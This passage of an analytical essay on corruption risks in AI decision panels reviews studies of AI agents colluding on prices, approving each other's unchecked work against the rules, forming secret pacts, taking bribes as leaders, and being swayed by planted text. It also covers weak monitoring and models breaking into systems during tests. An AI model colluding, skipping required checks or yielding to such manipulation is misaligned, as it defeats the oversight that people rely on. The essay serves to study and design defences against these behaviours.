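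| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| A patient agent and a simple learning program | 8% |
| The same, after the program has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
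| Five patient agents | 3% |

The third row comes closest to testing whether evidence about a partner matters. Giving one agent less access to rivals' past prices removed about two thirds of the increase. The direction of this drop fits the theory, but the agent may also have used those prices for ordinary competition, so some of the drop could have another cause.

The other rows contain mixed evidence on how to put together a group that will not collude. Five sellers hardly raised prices, but three raised them more than two did, though they took longer to do it. Pairing a language model with a quite different kind of program nearly ended collusion, but pairing a large language model with a smaller one did not, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed.

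Telling agents not to collude may not reliably prevent collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that agents based on GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. However, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents in a similar market still tended to collude after being told not to.

### Agents that approve each other's unchecked work

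An experiment by Shi and colleagues, described in *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), is closer to an oversight panel. Two agents each solve a task and then check the other's work, ten times in a row. They may accept work only after reading the complete log of how the other agent did it. The logs usually run to at least 3,000 characters, but the agents can exchange only about 1,000, so the rule allows them only to reject.

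The reward encourages them to break this rule. An agent earns 10 points for accepting correct work or rejecting faulty work. If its partner is right with probability p, an agent that doesn't check the log earns an average of 10p points by accepting and 10(1 − p) by rejecting. In Luo and colleagues' version, p was about 0.87, so accepting earned about 8.7 points on average and rejecting about 1.3. The agents learned from experience that accepting earned more. In Shi and colleagues' tests of ten models, agents began accepting each other's work without checking it in 93.6% of runs.

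Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, examined whether this behaviour stops when the reward does. Cahyono let pairs play until both agents had accepted unchecked work twice, saved their memories, and then continued from that point with one thing changed. There were 15 saved pairs for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted without the log:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
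|---|---|---|---|
| None, the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each unchecked acceptance costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops, and both agents lose their memories | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never behaved this way, so the reward started the behavior and the agents' memories kept it going. Replacing one agent weakened the other's habit in two of the three models but did not end it. After the reward stopped, the remaining agent still accepted unchecked work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna (down from 88% with its old partner), 56% for Gemini (down from 100%) and 99% for DeepSeek, while the newcomer never did. When the reward continued, most newcomers soon began accepting unchecked work too, including in 69 of the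 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model.

Cahyono calls this collusion, but little of it looks like an exchange of favours. An agent gains by accepting whether or not its partner does the same. Only nine of the 45 pairs had made an explicit agreement, and in the others one agent had relaxed the rule on its own. Since neither agent was trading its approval for the other's, hiding their verdicts from each other would probably not have stopped them.

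Giving the agents more information did stop them. Cahyono lifted the limit on messages so that complete logs could get through, and planted faulty work. Agents that had been accepting everything accepted only two of the 135 faulty pieces. Duclaux and colleagues' programs colluded more when they had more information about a partner, but they were learning how the partner would respond to them. Cahyono's agents learned whether the partner's work was good, which is what a reviewer is supposed to find out. A panel could in principle give its members the evidence about a case without telling them about one another.

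Luo and colleagues changed the training instead. When the log is missing, the model gets no points for rejecting work and loses a point for accepting it, even if the work turns out to be correct. When the log is available, the model gains a point for a correct verdict and loses one for a wrong one. On new tasks, this cut the share of rounds in which both agents accepted unchecked work from 65% to 1%, with no detectable change in how well they did their own tasks. The trained model also followed the rule when its partner had not been trained this way.

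A fixed penalty for accepting faulty work would be harder to get right. Luo and colleagues calculate that if a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, the extra penalty for accepting faulty work must exceed

(4p − 2)/(1 − p).

That is about 11 at p = 0.87 and about 196 at p = 0.99. The more reliable the agents become, the larger the penalty needed to make them check.

### Secret pacts between players

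*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) studies deals that are more clearly exchanges of favours. In one of its games, Liar's Bar, four players take turns laying cards face down and stating what the cards are, and only the next player may challenge the claim. The researchers offered players a private channel to one other player and told them it was secret and unfair to the rest. The channel opened only if both players accepted.

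Ten of twelve models always accepted the channel, even though its description mentioned unfairness. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused it, but when the description was neutral, Qwen accepted 58% of the time and Claude accepted every time. Raising ethical concerns reduced acceptance to almost zero in most of the larger models. A model's refusal of a deal openly described as corrupt is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse a similar deal described neutrally.

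Claude's refusal also protected others. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the channel but often chose Claude as its partner. Claude turned down these invitations, so only 30% of the offers led to an open channel.

Once the channel was open, about 74% of the players' messages included a promise not to challenge each other. The share of possible challenges they made fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. This is a kind of vote trading, since each player gives up its chance to check the other.

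Challenges in this game are public, so a player finds out at once if its partner breaks the promise. That may have helped the pacts last, but Zeng and Rudzicz did not test a version with hidden challenges. They also studied play only among small models (7 to 8 billion parameters), which may have kept their promises without considering whether anyone could check. The larger models only decided whether to accept the offer.

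### The same evidence supports useful agreements

Agents that cannot check on each other may also be unable to make agreements that everyone would want. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied contracts between agents that learn by trial and error. One agent proposes that certain actions will trigger a payment from one agent to another, and the contract takes effect only if all of them accept. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects while the other cooperates has to pay the other 1.5:

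| First agent, second agent | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Cooperate, defect | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Defect, defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Without the contract, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The contract makes cooperating the better choice for each agent and raises each one's payoff from −2 to −1, so both should accept it.

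Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if one agent can propose any contract, and everyone can see all the actions, every stable result gives the agents the highest possible total payoff. Groups of two, four and eight agents reached that result in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Contracts also helped in harder games. In Cleanup, agents earn points by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. Contracts let the agents pay whoever cleaned. In another game, an ambulance paid cars to let it pass.

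These contracts need evidence of what each agent did. If the actions are hidden, the situation that follows must at least show whether an agent broke the agreement, and which one. A system that made every deviation undetectable would therefore prevent these contracts as well as collusion. The experiments also avoid the enforcement problem, because the contract changes the agents' rewards automatically and no agent can refuse to pay.

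The contracts do not guarantee a fair division. In the theorem, the agent that makes the proposal takes the whole gain and leaves the others no better off. If several agents can make proposals, the total payoff may fall short of the maximum.

People use conditional promises for good and bad purposes too. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives two examples. In an ordinary legal contract, each side's commitment depends on the other's. Sellers who promise to match any competitor's lower price also make a conditional commitment, which can keep prices at monopoly levels because no seller gains customers by cutting prices.

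Each agent in Christoffersen and colleagues' games can veto a contract that would hurt it. Customers have no veto over a price-matching promise, and the people who rely on an oversight panel would have none over a deal between its members. Under the theorem, contracts maximise the total payoff of the agents that sign them. If two reviewers would both rather approve everything than do the work of checking, a contract could bind them to approving everything.

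## Attempts to influence AI deciders

A language model has no bank account and usually keeps nothing once a task ends, so it cannot use a bribe as a person would. An offer of money might still influence it, because it learned from human writing or because it has been instructed to earn points. A buyer could instead pay to influence the text the model reads or the people who run it.

### Promising a model money

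Some users promise language models tips, or threaten them, in the hope of better answers. The Wharton report *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, and Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 Flash. The models answered 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, each 25 times under each of nine prompts. Some prompts included a promise of $1,000 or a trillion dollars for a correct answer. Others included a threat to punch the model, kick a puppy or shut the model down.

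Neither tips nor threats had a reliable effect. Five of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant on the science questions, and ten of 40 were on the engineering questions. The largest improvement, almost 10 percentage points, came from a prompt that told Gemini 2.0 Flash it needed money for its mother's cancer treatment and would receive a billion dollars. The shutdown threat, written as an email, lowered both Gemini models' engineering scores because they responded to the email instead of answering the question.

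On individual questions, a prompt could raise accuracy by up to 36 percentage points or lower it by up to 35. Some of this must be chance, because if a model is right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 answers has a standard error of 14 points even when the prompts are identical.

A promised tip is a weak test of bribery because it rewards the model for something it is already trying to do. A bribe pays a decider to go against their own judgement, but here the cost c is zero, and the model may be unable to do better whatever it is offered. The promise is also hard to believe, since the prompts gave no way of paying the money. A better test would offer something the model is instructed to pursue, in exchange for a decision that conflicts with its duty.

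### Payments that count within a game

Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran a test much closer to this. In each of 4,320 games, five AI agents received 10 points a round for 15 rounds and chose how much to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool returned between 0.3 and 0.7 points to every player, so contributing raised the group's total but lowered the contributor's own. One agent was the leader throughout and could fine the others. In some games, the other agents could also offer the leader points, with a private note. The leader could take the points and fine the sender anyway.

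All the agents had instructions to maximise their own points, and some leaders had further instructions about the group. When the leaders ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, these were the average fines for members who contributed nothing:

| Leader's instructions | Member offered nothing | Member offered a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own points | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Also maximise the group's points | 2.1 | 0.4 |
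| Put the group first if the two conflict | 2.3 | 0.7 |

If each point contributed to the pool returns 0.5 points to every player, a member who contributes nothing keeps 10 points and gives up 5, for a gain of 5. A fine of 7.7 turns that into a loss of 2.7. If the member pays the leader one point and is fined 1.8, the member comes out 2.2 ahead, assuming the leader does not fine full contributors. The leader was still lenient when told to put the group first. However, members chose when to make offers, so part of the difference in fines could come from the games they chose.

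In groups that ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, members rarely offered the leader anything, and the leaders showed no comparable leniency when they did. These leaders instead fined too much, which reduced the group's earnings.

Under the smallest-bribe condition, Luna leaders were lenient even though a leader kept an accepted payment whether or not it fined the sender. The players met 15 times, however, so a lenient leader could expect more offers. Luna members who escaped a fine after making an offer kept paying the leader and contributing nothing about three-quarters of the time or more. They needed no other proof of the leader's decision because each member could see its own fine.

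Baltaji and Varshney also tried showing every player the past contributions, offers and fines. In the Luna groups, offers to the leader tripled or quadrupled, and earnings fell by a further 7.3% under leaders told only to maximise their own points. They then added a scripted member that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point each round. With this member present, showing players the history lowered earnings by 15.2% and 12.4% under two of the three kinds of Luna leader, and by 4.5% to 8.6% in the Haiku groups.

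Openness may have done harm because it let members see that bribes worked but gave them no way to remove the leader. Dal Bó likewise found that public votes help only when constituents can act on what they see. In Haiku groups without the scripted member, where bribes were rare, openness raised earnings by 9.1% under leaders who put the group first. The researchers published everything together, so the experiment cannot show whether members reacted to the leader's conduct or to each other's contributions.

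In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents elected a manager every five rounds, and candidates could privately offer voters rewards for their votes. When managers were unpaid, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus made such offers. When managers received a salary, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 did so too, though much less often. GPT-4o made none in either case.

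Both sides kept their word in only 18% of these deals that the researchers could trace. The voter broke the deal in 39% and the manager in 33%. If the voter had already delivered in the deals that managers broke, a voter who delivered had only about a one-in-three chance of getting the reward, which would then have to be worth about three times c. Seyedin and colleagues did not vary whether candidates could see the votes, so the experiment does not measure how many more deals a receipt would have made possible. They also ran each condition only five times, on models that are now old.

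How an institution divides authority may matter as much as which model it uses. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) had agents play government bodies under three arrangements of powers. GPT-5-mini agents abused their authority or exchanged favours in 75% of runs under their worst arrangement, and in 30% under one that spread authority and oversight more widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did best under the wider arrangement, at 0%, but its worst result, 60%, came under a different arrangement from GPT-5-mini's. One small Qwen model reached 100% under all three. An AI judge scored the results, and there were few runs of each kind, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

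### Rewards for the person the model serves

A buyer might instead offer the reward to the person on whose behalf the model works. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) had nine current models help a fictional auditor estimate items in a client's accounts, such as a reserve for unpaid bills. The client's figure was always $1.1 million below what the auditors expected. Documents justified half of the difference, so the best estimate was midway between the two figures.

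After each model gave its estimate, an audit firm partner, a colleague or the client's finance chief objected without offering new evidence. In some versions, the partner also hinted at a promotion for Lee, or the finance chief hinted at a job.

The hints made the models less likely to change their estimates as requested. The models did so in 52 of 1,484 trials with a hint, compared with 194 of 1,484 trials where the objector added an irrelevant sentence instead. When the client's finance chief hinted at a job, the models referred the matter to a more senior auditor in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 of 742 trials with the irrelevant sentence.

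The three GPT-6 models referred the partner's hint of promotion upwards in 72% of trials, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. Wang notes that the profession's ethics code treats a client's job offer as a threat to independence, but leaves auditors to judge what to do about such a hint from a superior. The models' behaviour differed only where the rules were not explicit.

The hints were mild and the benefit went to Lee, so the experiment does not show how a model would respond to a larger reward or to one for itself. It does suggest that an open offer can warn a model that something is wrong. Some models also lowered the estimate without an offer. When the partner just called it too high, Google's Gemma 4 31B lowered it in all 38 trials, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B did so in 43 of 48. The GPT-6 and Claude models nearly always refused.

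### Writing for the model

Anyone who writes text that a model reads can try to influence its decision without offering a reward. The political scientist Andrew Hall tried this in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* after reports that JPMorgan was replacing its outside advisers on shareholder votes with an AI system. The bank votes on behalf of clients with $7 trillion in assets.

Hall wrote instructions for Claude Sonnet 4 based on the principles of ISS, one of the two dominant proxy advisers. The model's votes matched ISS's recommendations on more than 90% of 35 real shareholder proposals. Small changes to the instructions noticeably changed how often they matched, so whoever writes the instructions has considerable influence over the votes.

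Hall then changed the proposals. A version of the model without the ISS principles responded to many kinds of rewording, while the ISS version was much harder to influence. But the ISS version reversed its recommendation on one controversial proposal, which asked Disney to report on its diversity programmes, after Hall added a section on how to evaluate it. The section described the subject as a priority for institutional investors and named major asset managers as supporters. Hall concedes that such a section would look out of place in a real proposal. Text planted for the model to read also reversed the vote of a second system, built on Claude Opus 4.5, although Hall finds that advanced models often recognise such text as an attack.

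These demonstrations don't include figures for how often each kind of change worked, and Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models, including the two that Wang tested. But *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports the same weakness in GPT-5.5, which changed its financial recommendations in response to invented endorsements and false urgency. Hall recommends instructing models to disregard claims about who supports a proposal and to consider what it would require. Wang's results suggest this may help, since the models resisted pressure best where the rules were clear.

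### Testing a text in advance

A campaigner can test 200 versions of a proposal on copies of a model, each of which reads its version as if it were the first, and then submit only the version that works. A human voter shown all 200 would not react afresh to each, because they would remember the earlier ones, and they might tell someone.

Suppose a share s of the possible wordings would produce the decision the buyer wants, and testing one costs t. The buyer expects to spend

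t/s.

If one wording in 200 works and each test costs 5 cents, finding one that works costs $10 on average. A bribe has to cover c for each decider, but a wording that works on one copy of a model should usually work on every other copy with the same instructions. A vote-buyer can therefore spend money on finding a wording instead of on bribes, and may get more votes for it.

Using different models makes the search for persuasive wording harder. Suppose a panel has three models, and each wording has an independent 1-in-200 chance of persuading each one. Only about one wording in 13,400 would persuade at least two, so if testing a wording on all three cost 15 cents, the search would cost about $2,000. The real cost would probably be lower, because wording that persuades one model may persuade another, and the buyer can learn from failed attempts. Hall expects that if three AI systems came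 to control most shareholder votes, companies and activists would study those systems instead of trying to persuade shareholders.

This method is open only to people who can influence what the model reads, such as a bidder for a contract or the sponsor of a proposal. For an oversight panel, the AI system under review may write that text, and it could produce and compare wordings much faster than a person.

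A buyer who cannot test a model directly has to predict its vote. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) built an AI voter on GPT-4o-mini and gave it about 3,380 past proposals from eight DAOs, along with forum discussions, voting patterns and market data. Its choices matched the final results 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average regular voter. Most of these votes were easy to predict, since the winning option averaged 94% of the voting weight. On the 156 proposals where the winning option had no more than 60%, the AI voter matched the result only 54.2% of the time, so it would have been a poor guide to the close votes where a buyer has most reason to intervene.

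A buyer who wants to influence an AI voter needs to know how stable its choices are. Capponi and colleagues also ran their system using only what was known when each proposal appeared, without the later discussion or vote counts. For 96% of proposals, it made the same choice as it did at the end of voting. Someone with a copy of the system could therefore have predicted nearly all its votes before voting began, and rewritten a proposal if they didn't like the predicted vote.

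### Diella and the people behind the model

When Albania made an AI system called Diella its minister for public procurement in September 2025, the government presented it as immune to bribery. Albania's National Agency for Information Society had first developed Diella as a chatbot, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). Even if Diella has no use for money, the people who maintain such a system could be bribed to change its instructions, the documents it reads or the model it runs on.

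Prosecutors have since opened a major investigation into that agency, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere*, which cites the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* says the investigation concerns manipulated tenders and cooperation with a criminal group.

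ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), a wire report of 17 September, describes the agency as under investigation over an alleged tender-rigging scheme. The investigation is not a finding of guilt against the agency or its staff. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle money, but this is a critic's accusation, and the investigation does not prove it.

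The investigation also does not show that anyone tampered with a decision made by Diella. Officials can rig a tender before the decider sees any bids, for example by writing requirements that only one company can meet. An incorruptible minister, human or artificial, could then apply those requirements honestly and still choose the company that bribed the officials.

### Which routes need a receipt

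An operator who accepts a bribe could keep the money and change nothing, so the buyer needs evidence that the operator delivered. In procurement, the award of the contract may be evidence enough. For example, if a bidder would win 30% of the time without help, is certain to win with it, and pays only after winning, the gap between q₁ and q₀ is 0.7. For c = 10, the smallest bribe that works is then about 14. Hiding how the system decided would not remove this evidence, because the bidder has to learn who won. On a panel whose members have different operators, the result is weaker evidence about any one operator, so secret votes would help more. Secret votes would not help if an operator handed the buyer control of the model, as LobbyFi hands over control of the votes it sells.

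A buyer who promises the model a reward also needs to be able to check its decision. Members could see the fines in Baltaji and Varshney's games, but someone trying to buy one vote on a secret panel might have nothing similar to use.

Optimising a text to sway a model is a form of persuasion, so it requires no receipt and secret votes do not prevent it. The buyer only needs a way to test the model or predict its response beforehand.

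If a panel keeps its model or instructions private, the buyer can still build an imitation and check it against the panel's published votes. Hall did much the same with ISS, and 35 public recommendations were enough to show that the imitation was close.

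## Choosing who can check an AI panel

Suppose five AI models decide by majority vote whether an AI system may install new software on the computers that control a power grid. The company that sells the software will pay for approval. Each model has a separate operator who could change its vote. An operator who makes a model vote against its own judgement suffers a loss c, which may be a guilty conscience, a damaged reputation or the risk of dismissal.

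The smallest bribe that works is c divided by the difference between the operator's chance of being paid after complying with the buyer and the chance of being paid after defying the buyer. The information the panel publishes determines that difference.

### The price of one vote

If the panel publishes every vote, the buyer pays only after seeing an approval. The gap is 1 and the smallest bribe is c.

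If the panel flips each published vote at random 40% of the time, a real approval is published as an approval 60% of the time, and a real rejection is published as an approval 40% of the time. The gap is 0.2, so the bribe rises to 5c. But the flipping makes the record almost useless to everyone else. Even when all five models agree, the published votes show the opposite majority 32% of the time, so the panel has to announce the true verdict separately.

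If the panel publishes only the verdict, the buyer can promise to pay if the panel approves. One operator's vote changes the verdict only when exactly two of the other four models approve. If each of those four approves with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is

6p²(1 − p)².

On an even panel, where p is one half, the chance is 0.375 and the smallest bribe is 2.67c. On a sceptical panel, where p is one tenth, the chance is 0.0486 and the smallest bribe is about 20.6c.

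Flipping the votes protects the even panel less than the 5c figure suggests, because the buyer also learns the verdict and can ignore the published votes and promise 2.67c for an approval. On the sceptical panel, the flipped votes are better evidence than the verdict, so publishing them lowers the price from 20.6c to 5c or less.

The figure of 20.6c is also misleading, because buying one vote on a sceptical panel only raises the chance of approval from 0.4% to 5.2%. A buyer who needs the contract would try to buy three votes.

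### Buying a majority

The table gives the smallest total the buyer must promise, in multiples of c. In the last two columns, the three paid operators expect one another to comply.

| What the panel publishes | One vote, even panel | One vote, sceptical panel | Three votes, even panel | Three votes, sceptical panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| The number of approvals | 2.7 | 1.5 | 6 | 3.7 |
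| Only the verdict | 2.7 | 20.6 | 12 | 3.7 |

When the panel publishes only the verdict, a paid operator's vote matters if both unpaid models reject the proposal. This happens 25% of the time on the even panel and 81% of the time on the sceptical one. The sceptical panel is therefore harder to influence with a single bribe but cheaper to buy outright.

If the two unpaid models are certain to refuse, secrecy does not raise the price. Approval then requires all three paid operators to deliver, so an approval proves to the buyer that each of them did. The buyer can promise c to each, or 3c in total, just as if the votes were public.

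The buyer has to pay exactly three operators for this to work. If the buyer paid four, each would expect the proposal to pass without their own vote, and could reject it and still collect the money. With three, an operator who approves the proposal bears the cost c and receives nothing if one of the others backs out, so all three may refuse if they doubt one another. That doubt is a benefit of secret votes, but it disappears if one company operates three of the five models, because the company then decides all three votes.

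A unanimity rule makes the verdict even more revealing. If approval requires all five votes, an approval shows how every model voted, so the buyer can secure approval for 5c whether or not the panel publishes the votes. That is more than the 3c a majority costs, and one operator who refuses every bribe can stop the proposal. But a competing supplier, or anyone else who wants to block a useful action, has to buy only one vote.

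### Publishing the verdict or the tally

On the sceptical panel, the tally reduces the price of one vote from 20.6c to 1.5c, although it looks harmless on a panel with equal votes because it contains no names. The buyer promises to pay if the panel records at least one approval. The other models rarely approve, so a single approval very probably came from the operator who took the bribe.

On the even panel, the tally halves the price of three votes but does not change the price of one. The buyer promises each operator 2c if at least four models approve. An operator who complies then gets paid 75% of the time, and one who defects gets paid 25%.

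Publishing only the verdict avoids this, but then the public cannot tell a unanimous approval from one that passed by a single vote. People might reasonably want a second look at a close decision about a power grid. Adding random error to the totals would not help much, since a few votes decide the outcome on a panel this small.

The panel could instead publish each model's total approvals over a long period. Suppose a model votes on 100 proposals and approves about half. One changed vote is hard to see in that total, so a buyer who saw only the total would have to offer at least about 12.6c for one vote. Outsiders could still notice a model that approved far more than the others. Publishing totals works less well against a buyer who wants a model to approve everything, because a total of 100 out of 100 reveals every vote.

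### Drawing the members in secret

A buyer who does not know which models will sit on the panel has to bribe more operators. Suppose the panel has five members drawn at random from a pool of 20 models, each with its own operator. The buyer has to bribe 15 operators to have a 93% chance of controlling at least three members.

This does not necessarily cost the buyer much more. If the panel later publishes names and votes, the buyer pays only the operators whose models sat and approved, 3.75 on average. If the panel never publishes the names, the buyer can't tell whose models sat and has to pay all 15 operators after an approval, including at least ten who did nothing for it.

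The larger effect is on the risk of exposure. If each operator has a 5% chance of reporting the offer, approaching three carries a 14% risk that at least one reports it, and approaching 15 carries a 54% risk.

Random selection reduces accuracy. If the full pool would reject a proposal by 12 votes to 8, a random panel of five would approve it about 30% of the time. For this reason, Breckenridge and colleagues consider it unacceptable in many settings to use related methods that count only a random sample of the ballots. Figure skating had the same problem when it dropped some judges' marks at random. Zitzewitz cites an analysis showing that the silver and bronze medallists in pairs at the 2006 World Championships would have swapped places if every mark had counted.

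Somebody also has to make the draw. Critics of the skating reform worried that the people who designed the selection software could manipulate it. A panel could publish the random numbers afterwards so that anyone could check the draw, but this would also tell the buyer which operators to pay.

### Releasing reasoning traces later

A trace usually reveals the vote, so publishing it late only postpones the receipt. An operator who is sure of being paid and could earn 5% a year elsewhere would want 1.05c instead of c to wait a year. The delay protects more if the operator doubts that the buyer will pay. If the operator sees only an even chance of payment, the smallest bribe doubles to 2.1c. A blockchain contract that holds the money removes much of that doubt.

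Delay is more useful against someone trying to write a proposal that will persuade the models. Fresh traces show which arguments worked, but old ones help less if the panel has since replaced its models or instructions. As in Prat's model, waiting until the results are known to release the traces also reduces the incentive to vote to look good.

In exchange, outsiders lose the chance to point out a mistake before the AI system acts. A panel that decides on irreversible actions could release the evidence about the proposal before the vote and withhold the models' reasoning until later. Experts could then correct a false claim about the software without learning how any model intended to vote.

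### Limiting what members know about one another

Panel members can trade votes among themselves without an outside buyer. Duclaux and colleagues treat the information AI agents have about one another as a design choice. For the power grid decision, the designer could give each model the full technical file but hide the other models' identities, code and votes.

The simulations did not identify a safe level of partial secrecy, because the less cautious programs colluded with very little information. Panel members may also know things the designer cannot hide, such as that they are all copies of one model.

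Copies that read the same file will usually vote alike, so an operator who changes one copy's vote seldom changes the verdict, and a bribe for a single vote is poor value. But a text that persuades one copy is likely to persuade all five.

Isolation also prevents members from helping one another. Some methods of AI oversight depend on models challenging each other's arguments, and a model that finds a fault in the software should be able to tell the rest. Members could add findings to a shared file anonymously, and the panel could discourage copying by revealing the votes only after all five are in. Zitzewitz describes a similar worry in university departments, where some people oppose open votes because junior staff might imitate their senior colleagues.

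### Protecting operators and keys

A buyer who controls an operator's signing key can cast the vote directly and needs no receipt. The most important protection is therefore to have different organisations operate the models. Suppose each operator has a 10% chance of being corrupt. If one operator runs all five models, there is a 10% chance that the verdict is under corrupt control. If five unconnected operators run one model each, the chance that at least three are corrupt is less than 1%.

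Real operators are unlikely to be so independent. They may use the same cloud provider, buy the same model or hope for work from the same customers. The hope of future business can influence a vote without a bribe. Zitzewitz recalls a prediction that mutual funds would side with company managers more often if they had to publish their shareholder votes, because managers could withhold pension business from funds that opposed them. An AI company on the panel might have similar reasons not to offend a large customer, and secret votes would protect it.

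Secure hardware can keep the key where only an approved program can use it, and requiring two people to approve any change to the instructions makes tampering harder. The panel can also record each model's version and instructions before the model sees the proposal. These measures cost money and slow urgent repairs, but they don't hide anything the public needs to judge the panel. They also work against bribes that need no receipt, so they are worth having whatever the panel decides to publish.

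### What secret votes hide from the public

Most of these rules make it harder to find members who are biased or careless. Suppose each honest model approves one proposal in ten, but one of the five approves everything because of a fault. Anyone reading the individual votes would notice after 20 proposals, because the faulty model would have approved all 20 and the others about two each. Someone who saw only the verdicts would have much less evidence, since the fault raises the panel's approval rate from just under 1% to about 5%, and about a third of the time the panel would approve none of the first 20 proposals.

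Flipped votes would help a little, but slowly. Flipping 40% of votes shrinks any difference between two models' approval rates to a fifth of its real size, so an outsider would need roughly 25 times as many decisions to detect it.

Figure skating shows how quickly people can detect bias in a good public record. According to Zitzewitz, when judges' names were public, their bias towards their own countries was large enough to detect in as few as 20 to 25 performances. Institutions that adopt secrecy can also extend it. In 2010, the International Skating Union began shuffling the columns of anonymous marks, which stopped outsiders from working out how the random selection had affected results.

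Capture is harder to detect than a simple fault, because a bought model can vote honestly except when the buyer needs its vote. Public votes would at least let a journalist ask why a model that rejected nine similar proposals approved the tenth. But they would also help the buyer, who could check how the model voted, so publishing them is worthwhile only if somebody can then replace the operator or reverse the decision.

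Cotra (2026) makes a broader case for openness about AI risk in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI systems might escape human control and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify cleanly. When outsiders can read the evidence, they can reach their own conclusions, and other companies can copy methods that work. Outsiders also stand to gain less from moving fast than AI company employees do.

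This argument applies more strongly to the evidence in a case than to the votes. The public could see the tests of the power grid software, the estimates of what might go wrong and the panel's record of mistakes without seeing which models approved the installation. None of that would give a vote buyer a receipt unless it also revealed how a model voted.

### An auditor who can see the votes

The panel could give the full record to an appointed auditor. With designated-verifier proofs, it could prove to the auditor how each model voted without giving the auditor anything that would convince a buyer. Such a proof can establish that the panel counted the votes correctly, but not that installing the software was safe. To decide whether it was safe, the auditor would need other evidence and some judgement.

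METR, a nonprofit in California that evaluates AI models, has held a comparable position at Anthropic. It was judging a company's safety claims rather than a panel's votes, but it had access to evidence withheld from the public. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used the internal version of the company's report to examine its claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

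A careful member of the public would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably. There may be good reasons to withhold such examples, since describing how a monitor fails could help an AI system evade it. This is the best argument for an auditor, who can take the examples into account without publishing them.

METR's other work at Anthropic includes similar cases. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. After seeing additional private material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic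 thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Preparing for an outside check can also reveal mistakes. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models broke into real computer systems during tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR then found a set of transcripts the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, which had happened seven months earlier. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

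These examples come from one evaluator at one company, and a company that invites outside reviewers may be unusually willing to hear criticism. But they show that an appointed checker can publish a less favourable conclusion than the public evidence supports.

An auditor who leaks can undo much of the protection, however. Return to the sceptical panel, which publishes only its verdict and where one vote costs 20.6c. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the auditor will tell the buyer how the operator voted, in a way the buyer believes. The buyer pays according to the auditor's information if it arrives, and otherwise according to the verdict. The gap is now

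0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0486 ≈ 0.24,

so the smallest bribe falls to about 4.2c. Designated-verifier proofs do not remove this danger if the buyer trusts the auditor's word.

### Who checks the auditor

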